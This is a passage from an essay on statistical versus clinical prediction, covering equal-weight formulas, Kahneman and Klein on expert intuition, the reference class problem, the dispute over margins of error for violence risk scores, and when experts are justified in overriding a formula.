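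Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, also found that random weights reliably beat the experts in hiring, as long as the same weights applied to every candidate. The result came from three data sets with 847 people in all.

Different weightings of the same cues tend to give similar results. Suppose two cues, X and Y, are unrelated, and one formula counts Y double while the other counts X double. Dawes notes that their predictions still have a correlation of 0.80. If the cues have a correlation of 0.5, as test scores and grades might, the figure rises to 0.93. Getting a cue's direction wrong is much worse. If one formula adds twice Y to X and the other subtracts twice Y from X, the correlation for unrelated cues is −0.60.

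Adding features with equal weights can predict well even when the true rule isn't linear. In the ellipse experiment, the experimenters set each ellipse's value by multiplying its size, shape and greyness in pairs and adding the products. Simply adding the three features with equal weights still gave predictions that correlated 0.97 with the true values.

When there are few cases, chance patterns also distort fitted weights. Dawes recommends at least 15 or 20 cases for each cue before preferring fitted weights to equal ones. The table fits this advice fairly well. Equal weights did better in the Illinois data, which had 90 students and ten cues, while fitted weights did clearly better in the psychiatric data, which had 861 patients and 11 cues. As *Getting more wisdom from the crowd* notes, Davis-Stober and colleagues proved in 2010 that equal weights vary less than weights fitted by ordinary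 regression. Fitted weights did better in Grove's review, which is compatible with this if many of the studies had enough cases.

The choice of cues does matter. One of Goldberg's formulas added three of the 11 test scores and subtracted two others. It reached 0.44, compared with 0.34 for equal weights on all 11 and 0.39 for the best of the 29 psychologists. In Libby's bankruptcy study, the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities, used alone, classified 80% of the firms correctly, compared with 74% for the loan officers. Only nine of the 43 officers beat it.

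Libby's study also seemed to be an exception to the success of imitations, because 77% of the officers did better than the formulas fitted to their own judgements. Goldberg then noticed that some of the financial ratios had very lopsided distributions. After he rescaled them, 72% of the formulas did better than the officers they imitated. An imitation can therefore look worse than its original just because its cues were entered in an unsuitable form.

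Experts therefore still have an important job in Dawes's account, because somebody has to know which facts are worth recording and whether each is a good or a bad sign. If Jones's clinic has little data, its staff could choose a handful of relevant facts, agree which are good signs and which are bad, and add them up. They would probably lose little accuracy by not knowing the best weights.

### Where the explanations stop

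The mathematical argument assumes that past rates will hold for new cases and that the clinic can estimate them. Recht points out that too few cues, too many cues or missing data can spoil the estimates, and that an accurate rule can become inaccurate as the population changes. If new patients are completely unlike earlier ones, the formula is no use, but an expert whose experience comes from those earlier patients has the same problem.

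In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein examine when expert intuition can be trusted. Kahneman had spent a career documenting errors in judgement, while Gary Klein had studied experts who make good decisions under pressure, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They argue that expert intuition is the recognition of patterns stored in memory, so it is reliable only if the environment is regular enough to contain such patterns and the expert has had a good chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

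One of their examples is nurses in neonatal intensive care, some of whom could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't say how. When researchers questioned them about particular cases, they found that the nurses were using real signs. Some of these weren't yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nobody can develop this kind of skill at picking individual shares or forecasting politics many years ahead, because there are no such patterns to learn.

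Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by Shanteau that found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and accountants, and poor performance among clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges and people who select staff. The second group includes many of the occupations in the comparison studies, so those studies are good evidence about predicting grades, parole violations and recovery from mental illness, but weaker evidence about experts in more regular settings. Kahneman and Klein think that people with enough experience and feedback will usually find a strong, simple cue when one exists, and they reject the idea that the results show people are inept. Formulas do better when all the cues are weak, because statistical analysis can detect weak cues and a formula applies them every time.

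Even where both conditions hold, a formula may do better than an expert. Kahneman and Klein expect machines to outperform people in highly predictable settings too, because people's attention occasionally lapses. And once researchers have learned which signs the nurses use, they can put those signs into a formula, which would apply them more consistently than the nurses do. Building the formula requires a trusted list of cues, an outcome that people can measure reliably, plenty of similar cases and conditions that won't soon change. Where any of these is missing, a skilled person may be the best predictor available.

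Experts often can't get feedback on their judgements. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, note that physicians often don't find out whether they were right, because the patient doesn't return, the patient goes to another doctor, or the diagnosis stays uncertain. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid and checked them by feeling the patients' tongues. His hunches kept coming true because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was infecting them himself.

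Knowing the outcome may not be enough either. Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence in the learning experiments they reviewed that telling people how each case turned out improved their judgement, but telling them how the cues were related to the outcome did help. This makes sense when outcomes are uncertain, because the staff can learn little from one patient's result about how well they weighed the facts.

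Experts can't rely on how sure they feel, because Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt certain how each would turn out. Reports from the training school showed that his forecasts were almost worthless, but his feeling of certainty persisted.

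Skill at one task also doesn't carry over to another, even for the same person. Shanteau found nurses and physicians on both lists, and Kahneman and Klein think such mixed results are typical. Psychotherapists, for instance, get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements but very little on long-term ones. Jones's therapist may be very good at sensing that Jones is about to walk out of a session but have no special ability to predict whether he will be better in a year.

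## Average results and the individual case

Jones's therapist could accept every finding about formulas and experts and still ask how an average applies to Jones. Meehl addressed this question in the last paragraph of his 1954 book, which Recht quotes. He imagined a clinician who says that this patient is different, or that he feels surer this time. Meehl replied that someone should count how often the clinician is right when he feels that way, so "always the actuary will have the final word." If the clinician still does worse than the table, the clinic would do well to ignore him.

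In steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Nobody knows in advance how Jones will turn out. The staff can have at most a probability, and past frequencies are a good guide to it.
2. A clinic that decides about many patients is following a policy, even if nobody has written it down. "Use the formula unless we feel sure" is one such policy.
3. The right way to judge a policy is by its results over all the cases it covers.
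4. The staff's departures from the formula are part of a policy, so someone can count how often they turn out well.
5. Where researchers have counted, clinicians relying on their own judgement have usually done no better than the formula, and often worse.
6. The staff should therefore follow the formula for Jones unless they have a record showing that their departures pay off.

### Whether one person has odds

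The psychologist Gordon Allport had already rejected the first step in 1942. Suppose 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend. In a passage that Recht quotes, Allport denied that a particular delinquent from this group therefore has an 80% chance of reoffending. Allport thought the delinquent was either certain to reoffend or certain not to, and that someone who knew all the causes in his life could predict which, barring accidents.

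Allport may be right about the delinquent, but nobody making the decision knows all the causes. Dawid (2014) points out in *On Individual Risk* that a person can believe the future is completely fixed and still reasonably give a forecast of 40%. The forecast describes what follows from the available information, which is usually far from enough to determine the outcome. Allport's objection would be decisive only if clinicians could see the causes that the table leaves out, and hardly any clinicians claim to be certain.

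The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill gave a different reply in 1952. He argued that if every patient is so unlike the others that a statistician has nothing to count, then a doctor cannot learn from earlier patients either. Doctors choose treatments based on what they have seen in earlier cases, whether two or three or twenty.

Grove and Meehl argue that understanding an individual case still depends on generalisations. This is their answer to a defender of Allport, who could say that a good clinician works out what is driving this case instead of counting others. A historian explaining how the First World War broke out wants to understand one sequence of events, but has to assume that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want. In the same way, a therapist who expects Jones to drop out because he hates being told what to do is assuming something about people who hate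 being told what to do. The therapist's generalisation may be better than the formula's, but someone can still check it.

Grove and Meehl also give two examples to show that odds matter even when a choice is made only once. In the first, a doctor recommends an operation for a painful illness. The patient asks how often it works and how many people die during it, and the doctor replies that the patient is unique and shouldn't want to be "a mere statistic". Few patients would accept that answer. In the second, a dictator makes a prisoner play Russian roulette and lets him choose between two six-chamber revolvers, one with five live rounds and the other with one. The prisoner will pull the trigger only once, so his results can't average out over time. If he wants to live, he should still choose the revolver with one round, which gives him a five in six chance of surviving instead of one in six.

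I find no good answer to these examples as far as they go.

The revolver example shows that frequencies matter to a single decision. But in that example, the prisoner and the dictator both know how many rounds are in each revolver, and nobody has looked into the chamber. Jones's staff agree that odds matter, but they think they have extra information about his case, so they doubt that 0.75 is the right figure for him.

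### Which odds are his

Grove and Meehl accept that this is a real problem, and illustrate it with Meehl's own chance of dying within a year. An insurer could start from the death rate for white men aged 75. Meehl's damaged heart valve raised that figure. He was not overweight, walked five miles a day and had given up smoking, which lowered it. Some thickening of his heart muscle raised it again. Each figure is the correct death rate for a different group of men. The group whose rate the forecaster uses is called the reference class, and the difficulty of choosing it is the reference class problem.

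The philosopher Hans Reichenbach suggested using the narrowest class that still has enough cases to give a stable rate. Grove and Meehl object that stability is a matter of degree, so this advice doesn't determine how narrow the class should be. The advice also fails when a person belongs to two classes and neither contains the other. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) takes this problem from Dawid's work and describes it formally.

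Dawid's example is a student named Karl who is about to take a statistics exam. One could estimate his risk of failing from how often he fails other exams or from how often other students fail this one. Suppose, using invented figures, that Karl fails 10% of his other exams and 40% of other students fail statistics. Both figures are accurate and apply to Karl, and neither reference class is narrower than the other.

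A better forecast would use both facts, along with how hard exams are in general. If students fail 20% of all exams, the usual odds of failing are 1 to 4. Karl's odds are 1 to 9, which is four-ninths of that. Applying the same fraction to the statistics exam, where the odds are 2 to 3, gives odds of 8 to 27, or a risk of about 23%. But this calculation assumes that Karl's advantage is the same in every subject. If he is good at essays and bad at algebra, 23% is too low. The forecaster now has to choose a model instead of a class, and Dawid says that it is far from obvious how to do this.

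Even Karl's own record on the same exam might not reveal his chance of passing it. Suppose he can resit it as often as he likes, but each failure lowers his confidence and each pass raises it. Dawid compares this to drawing balls from an urn that starts with one red and one green ball. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. The share of red draws will eventually settle somewhere between 0 and 1, depending largely on the early draws. Wherever it settles, the chance of red on the first draw is a half. Dawid sees a possible parallel in criminal careers, where committing one offence may make another more likely.

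People readily treat a group's risk as their own. When the actress Angelina Jolie explained her preventive mastectomy in 2013, she wrote that doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Dawid thinks the number came from a testing company's website, which gave a risk of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. The figure was useful to her, but it described a group, and a different choice of group would have given a different figure.

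Dawid concludes that a person has no single true risk, only risks relative to different bodies of information. Grove and Meehl are inclined to think that each patient does have a real probability, but they agree that nobody knows what it is, so the disagreement makes little practical difference. *Clinical versus statistical prediction*, a 2005 review of Meehl's work, judged that nobody had significantly improved on his defence of applying group figures to individuals. Dawid's later paper does improve on that defence, because it explains what such a figure can mean for an individual.

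If Dawid had to assess a prisoner named Cain, he would use everything he knew about Cain and about people like and unlike him, and state the odds at which he would bet. Anyone who doubted the forecast could check how Dawid's earlier forecasts had turned out. But when the facts are more specific, there are fewer similar cases, which makes it harder to show that forecasts based on those facts are any good. Dawid thinks it may often be worth using a short list of facts to get dependable figures.

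So a weaker version of the first step of Meehl's argument still holds. The staff can assign Jones a probability, and frequencies are a good guide to it, but 0.75 is the rate for patients who share his recorded facts. In doubting that figure for Jones, the staff are in effect claiming that he also belongs to a smaller class with a lower rate.

### The dispute over margins of error

In 2007 three forensic researchers, Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke, argued that violence risk scores are too imprecise to use on individuals. One of their examples was the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, which sorts offenders into nine categories. Its developers had followed 618 people, and the share who committed further violence rose steadily from 0% in the lowest category to 100% in the highest, which contained nine people.

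In the fifth category, 35% of 116 people had reoffended. Because 116 is a small sample, the true rate for such people could be somewhat higher or lower. A standard formula, published by the statistician Edwin Wilson in 1927, gives a 95% margin of error:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of people, and z is 1.96. With p = 0.35 and n = 116, the margin runs from 27% to 44%. To get a margin for one offender, the three researchers put n = 1 into the same formula, and the margin widened to between 3% and 91%. The margins for all nine categories then overlapped almost completely, and the researchers called the results "virtually meaningless" for individuals.

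Mossman and Sellke (2007), in *Avoiding errors about ‘margins of error’*, replied that the formula is meaningless with n = 1 when the 35% comes from 116 people. The three researchers' own example shows the mistake. A player draws a card from an ordinary deck and wins unless it is a diamond. The researchers calculated a margin of 12% to 99% for a single draw. But 39 of the 52 cards win, so the chance of winning is exactly 75%, even though the outcome of any one draw is uncertain.

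Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, went further and showed that no formula could have produced what the three wanted from such data. They imagine two populations. In one, everybody has a 60% risk of reoffending. In the other, 60% of people are certain to reoffend and 40% are certain not to. If researchers pick two people at random from either population and follow them up, the chance that both reoffend is 0.36, the chance that exactly one does is 0.48, and the chance that neither does is 0.16. The probabilities also match for larger samples. As long as each person has only one recorded outcome, the data can't show whether people in a category differ in their risk.

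If researchers could observe each person five times, people whose outcomes were fixed would give the same result every time, while most people with a 60% risk would give a mixture. Repeated observation is feasible for migraines or epileptic seizures, so doctors can estimate a patient's risk from that patient's own history. It is not feasible for reoffending, because it would mean releasing the same offender five times.

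The difference between the two populations doesn't matter for a decision that has to be made now, because someone released at random from either has a 60% chance of committing a new offence. Mossman and Sellke argue more generally that differences people believe in but can't specify shouldn't affect a rational choice. The difference does matter when deciding whether to look for more facts. Further investigation is useless in the population where everybody has the same risk, but in the other it could in principle identify every future offender. Jones's staff therefore can't use a group rate of 0.75 to judge whether their extra facts about him are worth anything. They would need to know how patients with such facts had done.

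In *Authors' reply*, Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007) admitted that their method was improvised, and blamed the developers for using statistics that didn't allow a proper one. They added that if their margins were wrong, the true margins for individuals were unknown or impossible to calculate, which was just as bad for anyone using the scores in court. They were right that the spread of individual risks is unknown, as Imrey and Dawid agree, but it is equally unknown for a psychiatrist's opinion. Imrey and Dawid point out that every method of assessing risk would fail if narrow margins for individuals were required.

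In 2013 Hart and Cooke made a later version of the argument, using a better method but very little data. They studied 90 sex offenders, 16 of whom had got into trouble again, and found wide margins of error for people with a given score. Imrey and Dawid accept that these margins were calculated properly, but note that the margins describe groups of people who share a score and would shrink with a larger sample.

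Mossman (2015), in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, tried to settle the matter with a story about two sisters who inherit nine jars of pennies. They bet on whether the next coin drawn from a jar came from the Denver mint. After 618 draws, their results exactly match the figures for the nine risk categories. It would be silly for either sister to say she had no idea what to pay for a bet on the next penny. For the fourth jar, one sister would be indifferent about paying 17 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if she wins. The other would gladly pay that because she knows, as her sister doesn't, that the share of Denver pennies changes steadily from jar to jar.

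Mossman's story shows that group data can guide a bet on one coin. It also makes the problem look easier than it is for Jones, because someone draws the penny blindly from the jar and neither sister learns anything about it before she bets.

Weaknesses in the validation research are better statistical grounds for caution about these scores. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* reviewed 50 studies covering 10,460 people discharged from forensic hospitals in 12 countries, and rated 49 of the studies at high risk of bias. Forty-one reported only how well a tool ranked people, meaning how often it gave a higher score to someone who went on to offend than to someone who didn't. A tool can rank people well and still overestimate the risk for all of them, so a board that compares scores with a threshold also needs the tool to be well calibrated.

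### Bad outcomes under a good policy

In the second and third steps of his argument, Meehl treats the decision about Jones as part of a policy. This seems reasonable for a clinic that sees hundreds of veterans, and it explains why one bad outcome is poor evidence of a bad decision. Of the 68 men at Joliet who scored highest on Burgess's tally, only one violated parole. A board that released all 68 would have made excellent decisions overall, even if a newspaper had reported that one violation.

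Suppose Jones gets therapy and fails to respond. If the formula was right that his chance of responding was 0.75, the probability of failure was 0.25. If the staff were right that his chance was 0.6, the probability of failure was 0.4. The failure is therefore 1.6 times as likely if the staff were right, which is only slight evidence in their favour. Several failures together can be stronger evidence. If the clinic treats 20 patients with a forecast of 0.75 each, it should expect about five failures. Ten or more would occur only about 1.4% of the time if the forecasts were right, so that many would give the clinic good reason to suspect the formula.

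Averages can also hide failures. Dawid describes a forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every evening in a place where it rains every second day. Over a year, the forecasts match how often it rains, but the forecaster still gives a 50% chance for the odd-numbered days, when it always rains.

The same thing can happen to patients. Suppose the formula, which doesn't include living arrangements, gives each of 100 veterans a 0.75 chance of responding to therapy, and 75 of them respond. Of the 80 who live with family, 68 respond (85%), but of the 20 who live alone, only seven do (35%). With a threshold of 0.6, the clinic treats everyone, and 13 of the 20 who live alone go through a course of therapy that doesn't help them. The formula is perfectly calibrated for the 100 as a whole and may well predict better than the staff overall, but it greatly overestimates the chance that the veterans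 who live alone will respond.

This is the most serious weakness in judging a policy by its average, and the remedy is to break the results down further. With seven responses out of 20, Wilson's formula gives a range of 18% to 57%, all of it below the clinic's threshold. That would justify treating people who live alone as a separate class, but it depends on how the clinic found the group. Ten yes-or-no facts define 1,024 possible groups, as Grove and Meehl note, and a search through enough of them will turn up some with poor results by chance. The evidence would be much stronger if the staff had suspected the problem first and then checked it on new patients.

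Any staff member who noticed that people living alone did badly would have been right to object to the overall average. But that objection would also have been based on an average, the one for the smaller group of people living alone.

### Counting the departures

Grove and Meehl argue that clinicians have not usually been right when they disagreed with a formula. When the two agree about a patient, they are right or wrong together, so any difference in their overall accuracy must come from the patients on whom they disagree. If clinicians were usually right about those patients, they would have beaten the formula overall, and in most studies they didn't.

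That result establishes how clinicians in the studies did as a group, across all their disagreements with the formula. It doesn't show that every kind of disagreement was a mistake, and it isn't direct evidence about the staff at Jones's clinic. But Grove and Meehl insist that clinicians who claim to be exceptions must produce a track record.

Building a record of how often staff are right when they disagree with the formula takes longer than Meehl's closing paragraph suggests. Suppose they are right in 60% of these cases, which would make their judgement well worth having. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing that rate from coin-tossing by the usual statistical standard, they would need about 190 disagreements with known outcomes. At ten a year, that would take 19 years. A clinic without such a record has to rely on results from elsewhere, which favour the formula, but it can't conclude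 that its own staff's doubts are worthless.

Remembered cases are a less reliable guide than a record. Imrey and Dawid warn that cases in which a clinician saw what the statistics missed tend to come to light more often than cases in which the clinician was wrong. The people who benefit from a more accurate rule are also hard to identify. Nobody can tell, for example, which veterans would have missed out on therapy if the staff had relied on their impressions.

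### Recht's objection to the contest

Recht accepts the results of the comparison studies but objects to their design, which uses few possible outcomes, machine-readable facts and scoring by averages. In Recht's view, people had already made such problems mechanical before the studies began, so a mechanical procedure unsurprisingly wins. Governments and technology companies make more and more of life fit these conditions by recording people as standard data. Doctors and judges often take account of benefits that no one has recorded, and Recht argues that a decision's effect on the person concerned matters more to that person than its effect on the average.

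Recht anticipates the obvious reply by asking how anyone could compare two decision-makers except by the body of their work. A therapist who claims to predict better than the formula is claiming to be right more often, and only a collection of cases can show that. If we refuse to look at the cases together, nobody can tell whether the therapist is helping people like Jones, and the refusal does not protect him as an individual.

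This reply answers a rival claim about accuracy, but parts of Recht's criticism aren't about accuracy. The staff might think of an option that wasn't on the list, such as offering Jones six sessions and then deciding. A study of who best predicts the response to a full course can't show whether that is a good idea. The staff might also care about whether therapy helps Jones get on with his daughter, which the study didn't measure. In both cases the staff aren't making a rival forecast, so the formula's record gives no reason to overrule them.

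A clinic that keeps a record also doesn't have to use a plain average. It could give extra weight to the worst mistakes, or require that results for every group of patients meet a certain standard. As the derivation of the best rule showed, the choice of measure determines which procedure scores best, so people who dislike the result should examine the measure. Recht's criticism is strongest when the measure was chosen because it was easy to collect, and much weaker when patients would choose the same measure themselves, as most would with surviving an operation.

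### Accuracy and fairness to the person

A more accurate method can still be unfair to someone. Imrey and Dawid defend the statistics of risk scores but take no position on how courts should use them. They point out that democratic societies often put other values ahead of the best overall result. A score may build past discrimination into a calculation. Two well-made scores may also put the same person in different categories, with no objective reason to prefer either.

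The surgery and revolver examples don't help with this, because in both the person who runs the risk is also the person who hopes to benefit. Jones is in a similar position if he wants therapy. But when a parole board keeps Cain in prison because of his score, he loses his freedom for the sake of other people's safety.

*Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* reports the argument, from the psychiatrist George Szmukler and others, that when violence is rare, even a highly accurate tool will wrongly label many patients as dangerous. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients will become violent, and that a tool identifies 40 of them while wrongly flagging 190 of the other 950. Of the 230 patients it flags, 190 would not have become violent. Replacing the tool with a less accurate psychiatrist wouldn't solve this, since the psychiatrist would wrongly flag more people, miss more of the violent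 ones, or both. The example raises the question of how much anyone may do to a person because of a forecast, whether it comes from a tool or a psychiatrist.

Philosophers have discussed the related question of whether statistics alone can justify a court verdict. In an example that Judith Jarvis Thomson published in 1986, a taxi forces a woman off the road at night. She can't see its colour, but six in ten of the taxis in town belong to one company. The taxi is therefore more likely than not to be that company's, yet most people think it would be wrong to make the company pay on that evidence alone. A witness who saw the colour, and who is right only six times in ten, seems to offer better evidence. Thomson's explanation was that the witness's report, unlike the market share, has a suitable causal connection to the accident.

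David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher offered another explanation in 2012. If a different company's taxi had been responsible, the market share would have been the same, but the witness would probably have reported a different colour. They argued that this difference matters mainly because of incentives. A company that knows it will pay according to its market share has less reason to make its drivers careful. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer was more sceptical of the distinction. In a 2003 book he argued that evidence that looks individual also depends on generalisations, including ones about how reliable witnesses are. His argument is similar to Hill's reply about doctors.

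These arguments concern past acts, and they apply differently to forecasts. A crime that Cain hasn't committed can't have caused any evidence, so neither a score nor a psychiatrist's impression can meet Thomson's condition. Her argument gives a reason not to punish people for what they might do, but no reason to prefer the psychiatrist's forecast to the score. The point about incentives applies better to forecasts. A score that counts a prisoner's recent conduct gives him a reason to behave well, while one that counts his age at first arrest doesn't, even if it predicts just as accurately.

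People who are uneasy about this sometimes claim a right to be treated as an individual. If that right forbids using facts about other people to decide about Jones, no doctor could respect it, for the reason Hill gave. Grove and Meehl also reject the idea that using statistics is cold or degrading. A doctor who prescribes penicillin because it worked best in studies can still be kind to the patient.

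A more modest version is easier to defend. It requires the decision-maker to consider the relevant facts about the person, including any the rule omits, and to let the person point them out. Dawid suggests something like this for courts. A statute could list the facts that a risk assessment should use, and someone who thought it had missed an important fact about them could appeal if they made a good case. Whether the law already gives people such a right is a separate question. On this version, Jones's staff owe it to him to seriously consider the facts behind their doubts, but they may still decide to go with 0.75.

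## When a departure from the rule is justified

Meehl thought that knowing something else about a case could justify departing from a formula. In his 1954 book he imagined a table that predicts whether people will go to the cinema. In Recht's retelling, the table gives a Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going on a Friday, but this Friday Glotz has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the 90% and predict that Glotz will stay at home. Psychologists now use "broken-leg case" for any case with a rare, decisive fact that the rule does not include.

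In 1957 Meehl listed four features of the broken-leg case that make it safe to ignore the table. A broken leg is an objective fact that anyone can confirm by looking. Its link with staying at home is nearly certain, as everyone knows from seeing injured people. It doesn't interact with the other facts in the table, since a hip cast keeps people at home however much they like films. And the prediction doesn't depend on any doubtful theory.

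Suppose the staff think Jones will drop out of therapy because he hates being told what to do. Their theory could be correct, but it has none of Meehl's four features. Therapists may disagree about whether Jones is defiant or shy. Many people who dislike orders finish a course of treatment. The trait may matter a lot with a strict therapist and hardly at all with an easygoing one. And the step from resenting orders to quitting therapy relies on an account of personality that a psychologist from another school might reject.

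Other facts about Jones would give the staff a better reason to depart from the rule. If he is moving to another state next week, he is a broken-leg case. His having quit therapy three times before would be an objective fact that needs no theory, but some people who quit three times stay the fourth time, so the staff would need to know how much such a history lowers a patient's chances of staying.

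### How far the probability has to move

A new fact justifies an override only if it moves the probability across the decision threshold, and the threshold depends on how bad the two possible mistakes are. Suppose a wasted course of therapy does W units of harm, and turning away someone who would have responded does L units. For a patient with probability p of responding, the expected harm is (1 − p) × W from treating and p × L from refusing. Treating is therefore better when:

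p > W ÷ (W + L)

If a wasted course of therapy is as bad as a missed responder, the threshold is 0.5. A clinic with a threshold of 0.6 is in effect treating a wasted course as one and a half times as bad as a missed responder. Staff at that clinic who lower Jones's estimated chance of responding from 0.75 to 0.65 may be right, but they should still offer him therapy because 0.65 is above the threshold.

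Odds show how strong a fact has to be. Jones's 0.75 probability of responding means odds of 3 to 1, and the threshold of 0.6 means odds of 3 to 2. To bring him down to the threshold, a fact has to halve his odds, so it must be twice as common among patients with his score who fail to respond as among those who respond. A much weaker fact is enough for a patient who starts at 0.62, but less is at stake for him, because near the threshold treating and refusing treatment do about the same expected harm.

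The staff also have to recognise the fact correctly. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40% of the patients who fail and 10% of those who respond hate being told what to do. Knowing for certain that Jones had this trait would cut his chance of responding to 43%. But suppose the staff spot the trait in 70% of the patients who have it and wrongly see it in 20% of those who don't. They will then report it in 40% of failures and 25% of responders. Their report is only 1.6 times as common among failures, so it leaves Jones at 65%, still above the threshold. A plaster cast is a stronger reason to depart from the rule partly because anyone can see it.

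### A hundred patients like Jones

Suppose 100 patients each have a score of 0.75 and 75 of them would respond to treatment. Treating everyone produces 75 correct decisions. If the staff instead turn away 20 patients they have doubts about, and 8 of those 20 would have responded, they are right about 12 of the patients they turn away and 67 of the 80 they accept, for a total of 79 correct decisions. If 14 of the 20 would have responded, they are right about only 6 of the patients they turn away and 61 of those they accept, for a total of 67.

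Staff who turn away 20 patients break even if 10 of them would have responded, counting both mistakes equally, or 12 with a threshold of 0.6. If they had picked the 20 at random, about 15 would have responded. Staff who turn away 14 responders therefore do have some knowledge, since the patients they reject have a slightly lower success rate than the rest (70% compared with 76%), but not enough to justify overriding the rule.

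The formula's calibration also limits how often such doubts can be justified. Suppose the staff say that patients of a certain kind have only a 40% chance of responding. If they are right, 60% of those patients will fail. Only 25 of the 100 fail in total, so there can be at most 25 ÷ 0.6, or 41, patients of that kind. In general, if the formula gives a probability p and the staff claim that the true figure is c, the claim can be true of no more than this share of patients:

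(1 − p) ÷ (1 − c)

The limit of 41 patients assumes that every other patient is certain to respond. If nobody's chance is above 90%, the limit falls to 30. Staff who have doubts this strong about half of the patients with a predicted chance of 0.75 can therefore tell, before any results come in, that either the formula or many of their doubts must be wrong. The limit is stricter for Glotz, because if the table is right that he goes on 90% of Fridays, he can have a decisive reason to stay at home on at most one Friday in ten.

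Whether the staff have beaten the formula also depends on the scoring function. The table below shows the staff's Brier score (lower is better) if they state their forecasts as certainties ("he will respond") and if they give the actual success rate of each of their two groups.

| Of the 20 turned away, would have responded | Correct decisions | Brier score, stated as certainties | Brier score, stated as rates |
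| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 79 | 0.21 | 0.157 |
| 14 | 67 | 0.33 | 0.187 |
| 15 (random choice) | 65 | 0.35 | 0.1875 |

The formula's Brier score is 0.1875. Staff who make 79 correct decisions beat the formula's 75, but their Brier score is worse if they forecast with certainty, because each of their 21 mistakes receives the maximum penalty. If the clinic only has to decide whom to treat, and the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, it should prefer the staff's decisions whatever their Brier score, but the score matters if somebody else will use the forecasts. A second clinic with a threshold of 0.9 would want to know that the accepted patients had an 84% chance of responding, and would be misled by a forecast that they were certain to respond.

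The second row also has a practical use, because staff whose doubts are too weak to justify turning anyone away can still improve the forecasts very slightly by stating those doubts as small adjustments.

### Missing facts and wrong ones

In *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules*, the philosophers Bishop and Trout give an even clearer example than the broken leg. A psychologist they knew had built a rule for predicting whether people convicted of child sexual abuse would reoffend. When they asked about exceptions, the psychologist agreed that one should always correct the rule if it gives a dead person any chance of reoffending.

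A harder example is a prisoner with a high risk score who has had a stroke and can no longer walk. Anyone can confirm the paralysis, and it makes a street robbery unlikely, but he could still fire a gun or hurt someone who looks after him at home. Because the stroke greatly reduces the risk of only some of the offences in the forecast, the parole board has to ask which offences make up his risk. The case for an override is strong if he has only ever attacked strangers in bars, but much weaker if he has only ever attacked his wife.

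Bishop and Trout think an expert has the best chance of improving on a rule when it is "grounded", meaning that a well-tested theory explains why it works. One grounded rule predicts how far prostate cancer has spread from the patient's age, a blood test for prostate-specific antigen, a biopsy score and a scan. Doctors understand why all of these except age predict the spread, so they have some basis for recognising when one is misleading in a particular patient. Nobody has a comparable explanation for the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, which combines 12 facts such as trouble at primary school and separation from a parent before the age of 16. An assessor who thinks that the separation "doesn't count" in a particular case has only a plausible story to support that judgement. Bishop and Trout warn that even with a grounded rule, an expert may know which facts matter and still weigh them badly.

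Sometimes the rule uses the relevant fact, but the value entered is wrong. If a clerk has entered Jones's age as 94 instead of 49, the staff should enter 49 and calculate again. They have no reason to respect the first result, and correcting it isn't really a disagreement with the formula. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that the Netherlands began using in 2013 to detect welfare fraud. It wrongly accused 30,000 parents, often because of incorrect data, and the parents had no way to challenge the decision.

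It is harder to decide whether to override a score that merely looks odd. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined an American child-welfare hotline where a technical glitch made some risk scores wrong. Call workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores. Because of the glitch, the system had miscalculated facts about families' past contact with child welfare, but the workers could still see the correct records, so they had better evidence than a feeling that the score was wrong. If staff's only evidence of a malfunction is that the score surprises them, they have reason to check the inputs but not yet to override the score.

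Even checking scores for errors can distort the results if people do it selectively. Suppose errors raise scores as often as they lower them. An official who rechecks only the scores that favour release will correct only the errors that favoured release. Each correction is justified, but together they make the system harsher. An office can avoid this by checking a random sample, or by checking every score near the threshold.

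### New populations and old rules

A rule's record comes from particular people at a particular time. Researchers developed the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide mainly from violent patients at one psychiatric institution in Canada, and later found that it also worked for other groups. As far as Bishop and Trout knew, nobody had tested it on violent offenders in India. An assessor there who has no time to test it must still choose between the guide and unaided judgement. The guide might well do worse than it did in Canada, but judgement may also do worse in unfamiliar conditions. Bishop and Trout would bet on whichever has done better in similar situations.

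This is a good argument about which method better ranks people by how dangerous they are. It is less convincing when a decision depends on a threshold, because calibration then matters as well as ranking. Wang and colleagues report poor calibration in the Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use before trial. Its developers had data on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. But in some of the places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data, so courts there that apply the standard thresholds detain too many people.

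Suppose a tool comes from data in which 10% of defendants reoffend violently, and it gives a 20% risk to a defendant in a county where the rate is 1%. The overall odds of reoffending are 1 to 9 in the original data and 1 to 99 in the county, which is 11 times lower. Dividing the defendant's odds of 1 to 4 by 11 gives 1 to 44, or a risk of about 2%. This assumes that the facts the tool uses distinguish between people as well in the county as in the original data. A local judge who thinks the scores are too high is therefore right, but the same correction applies to every defendant in the county, so it doesn't justify releasing only those who make a good impression.

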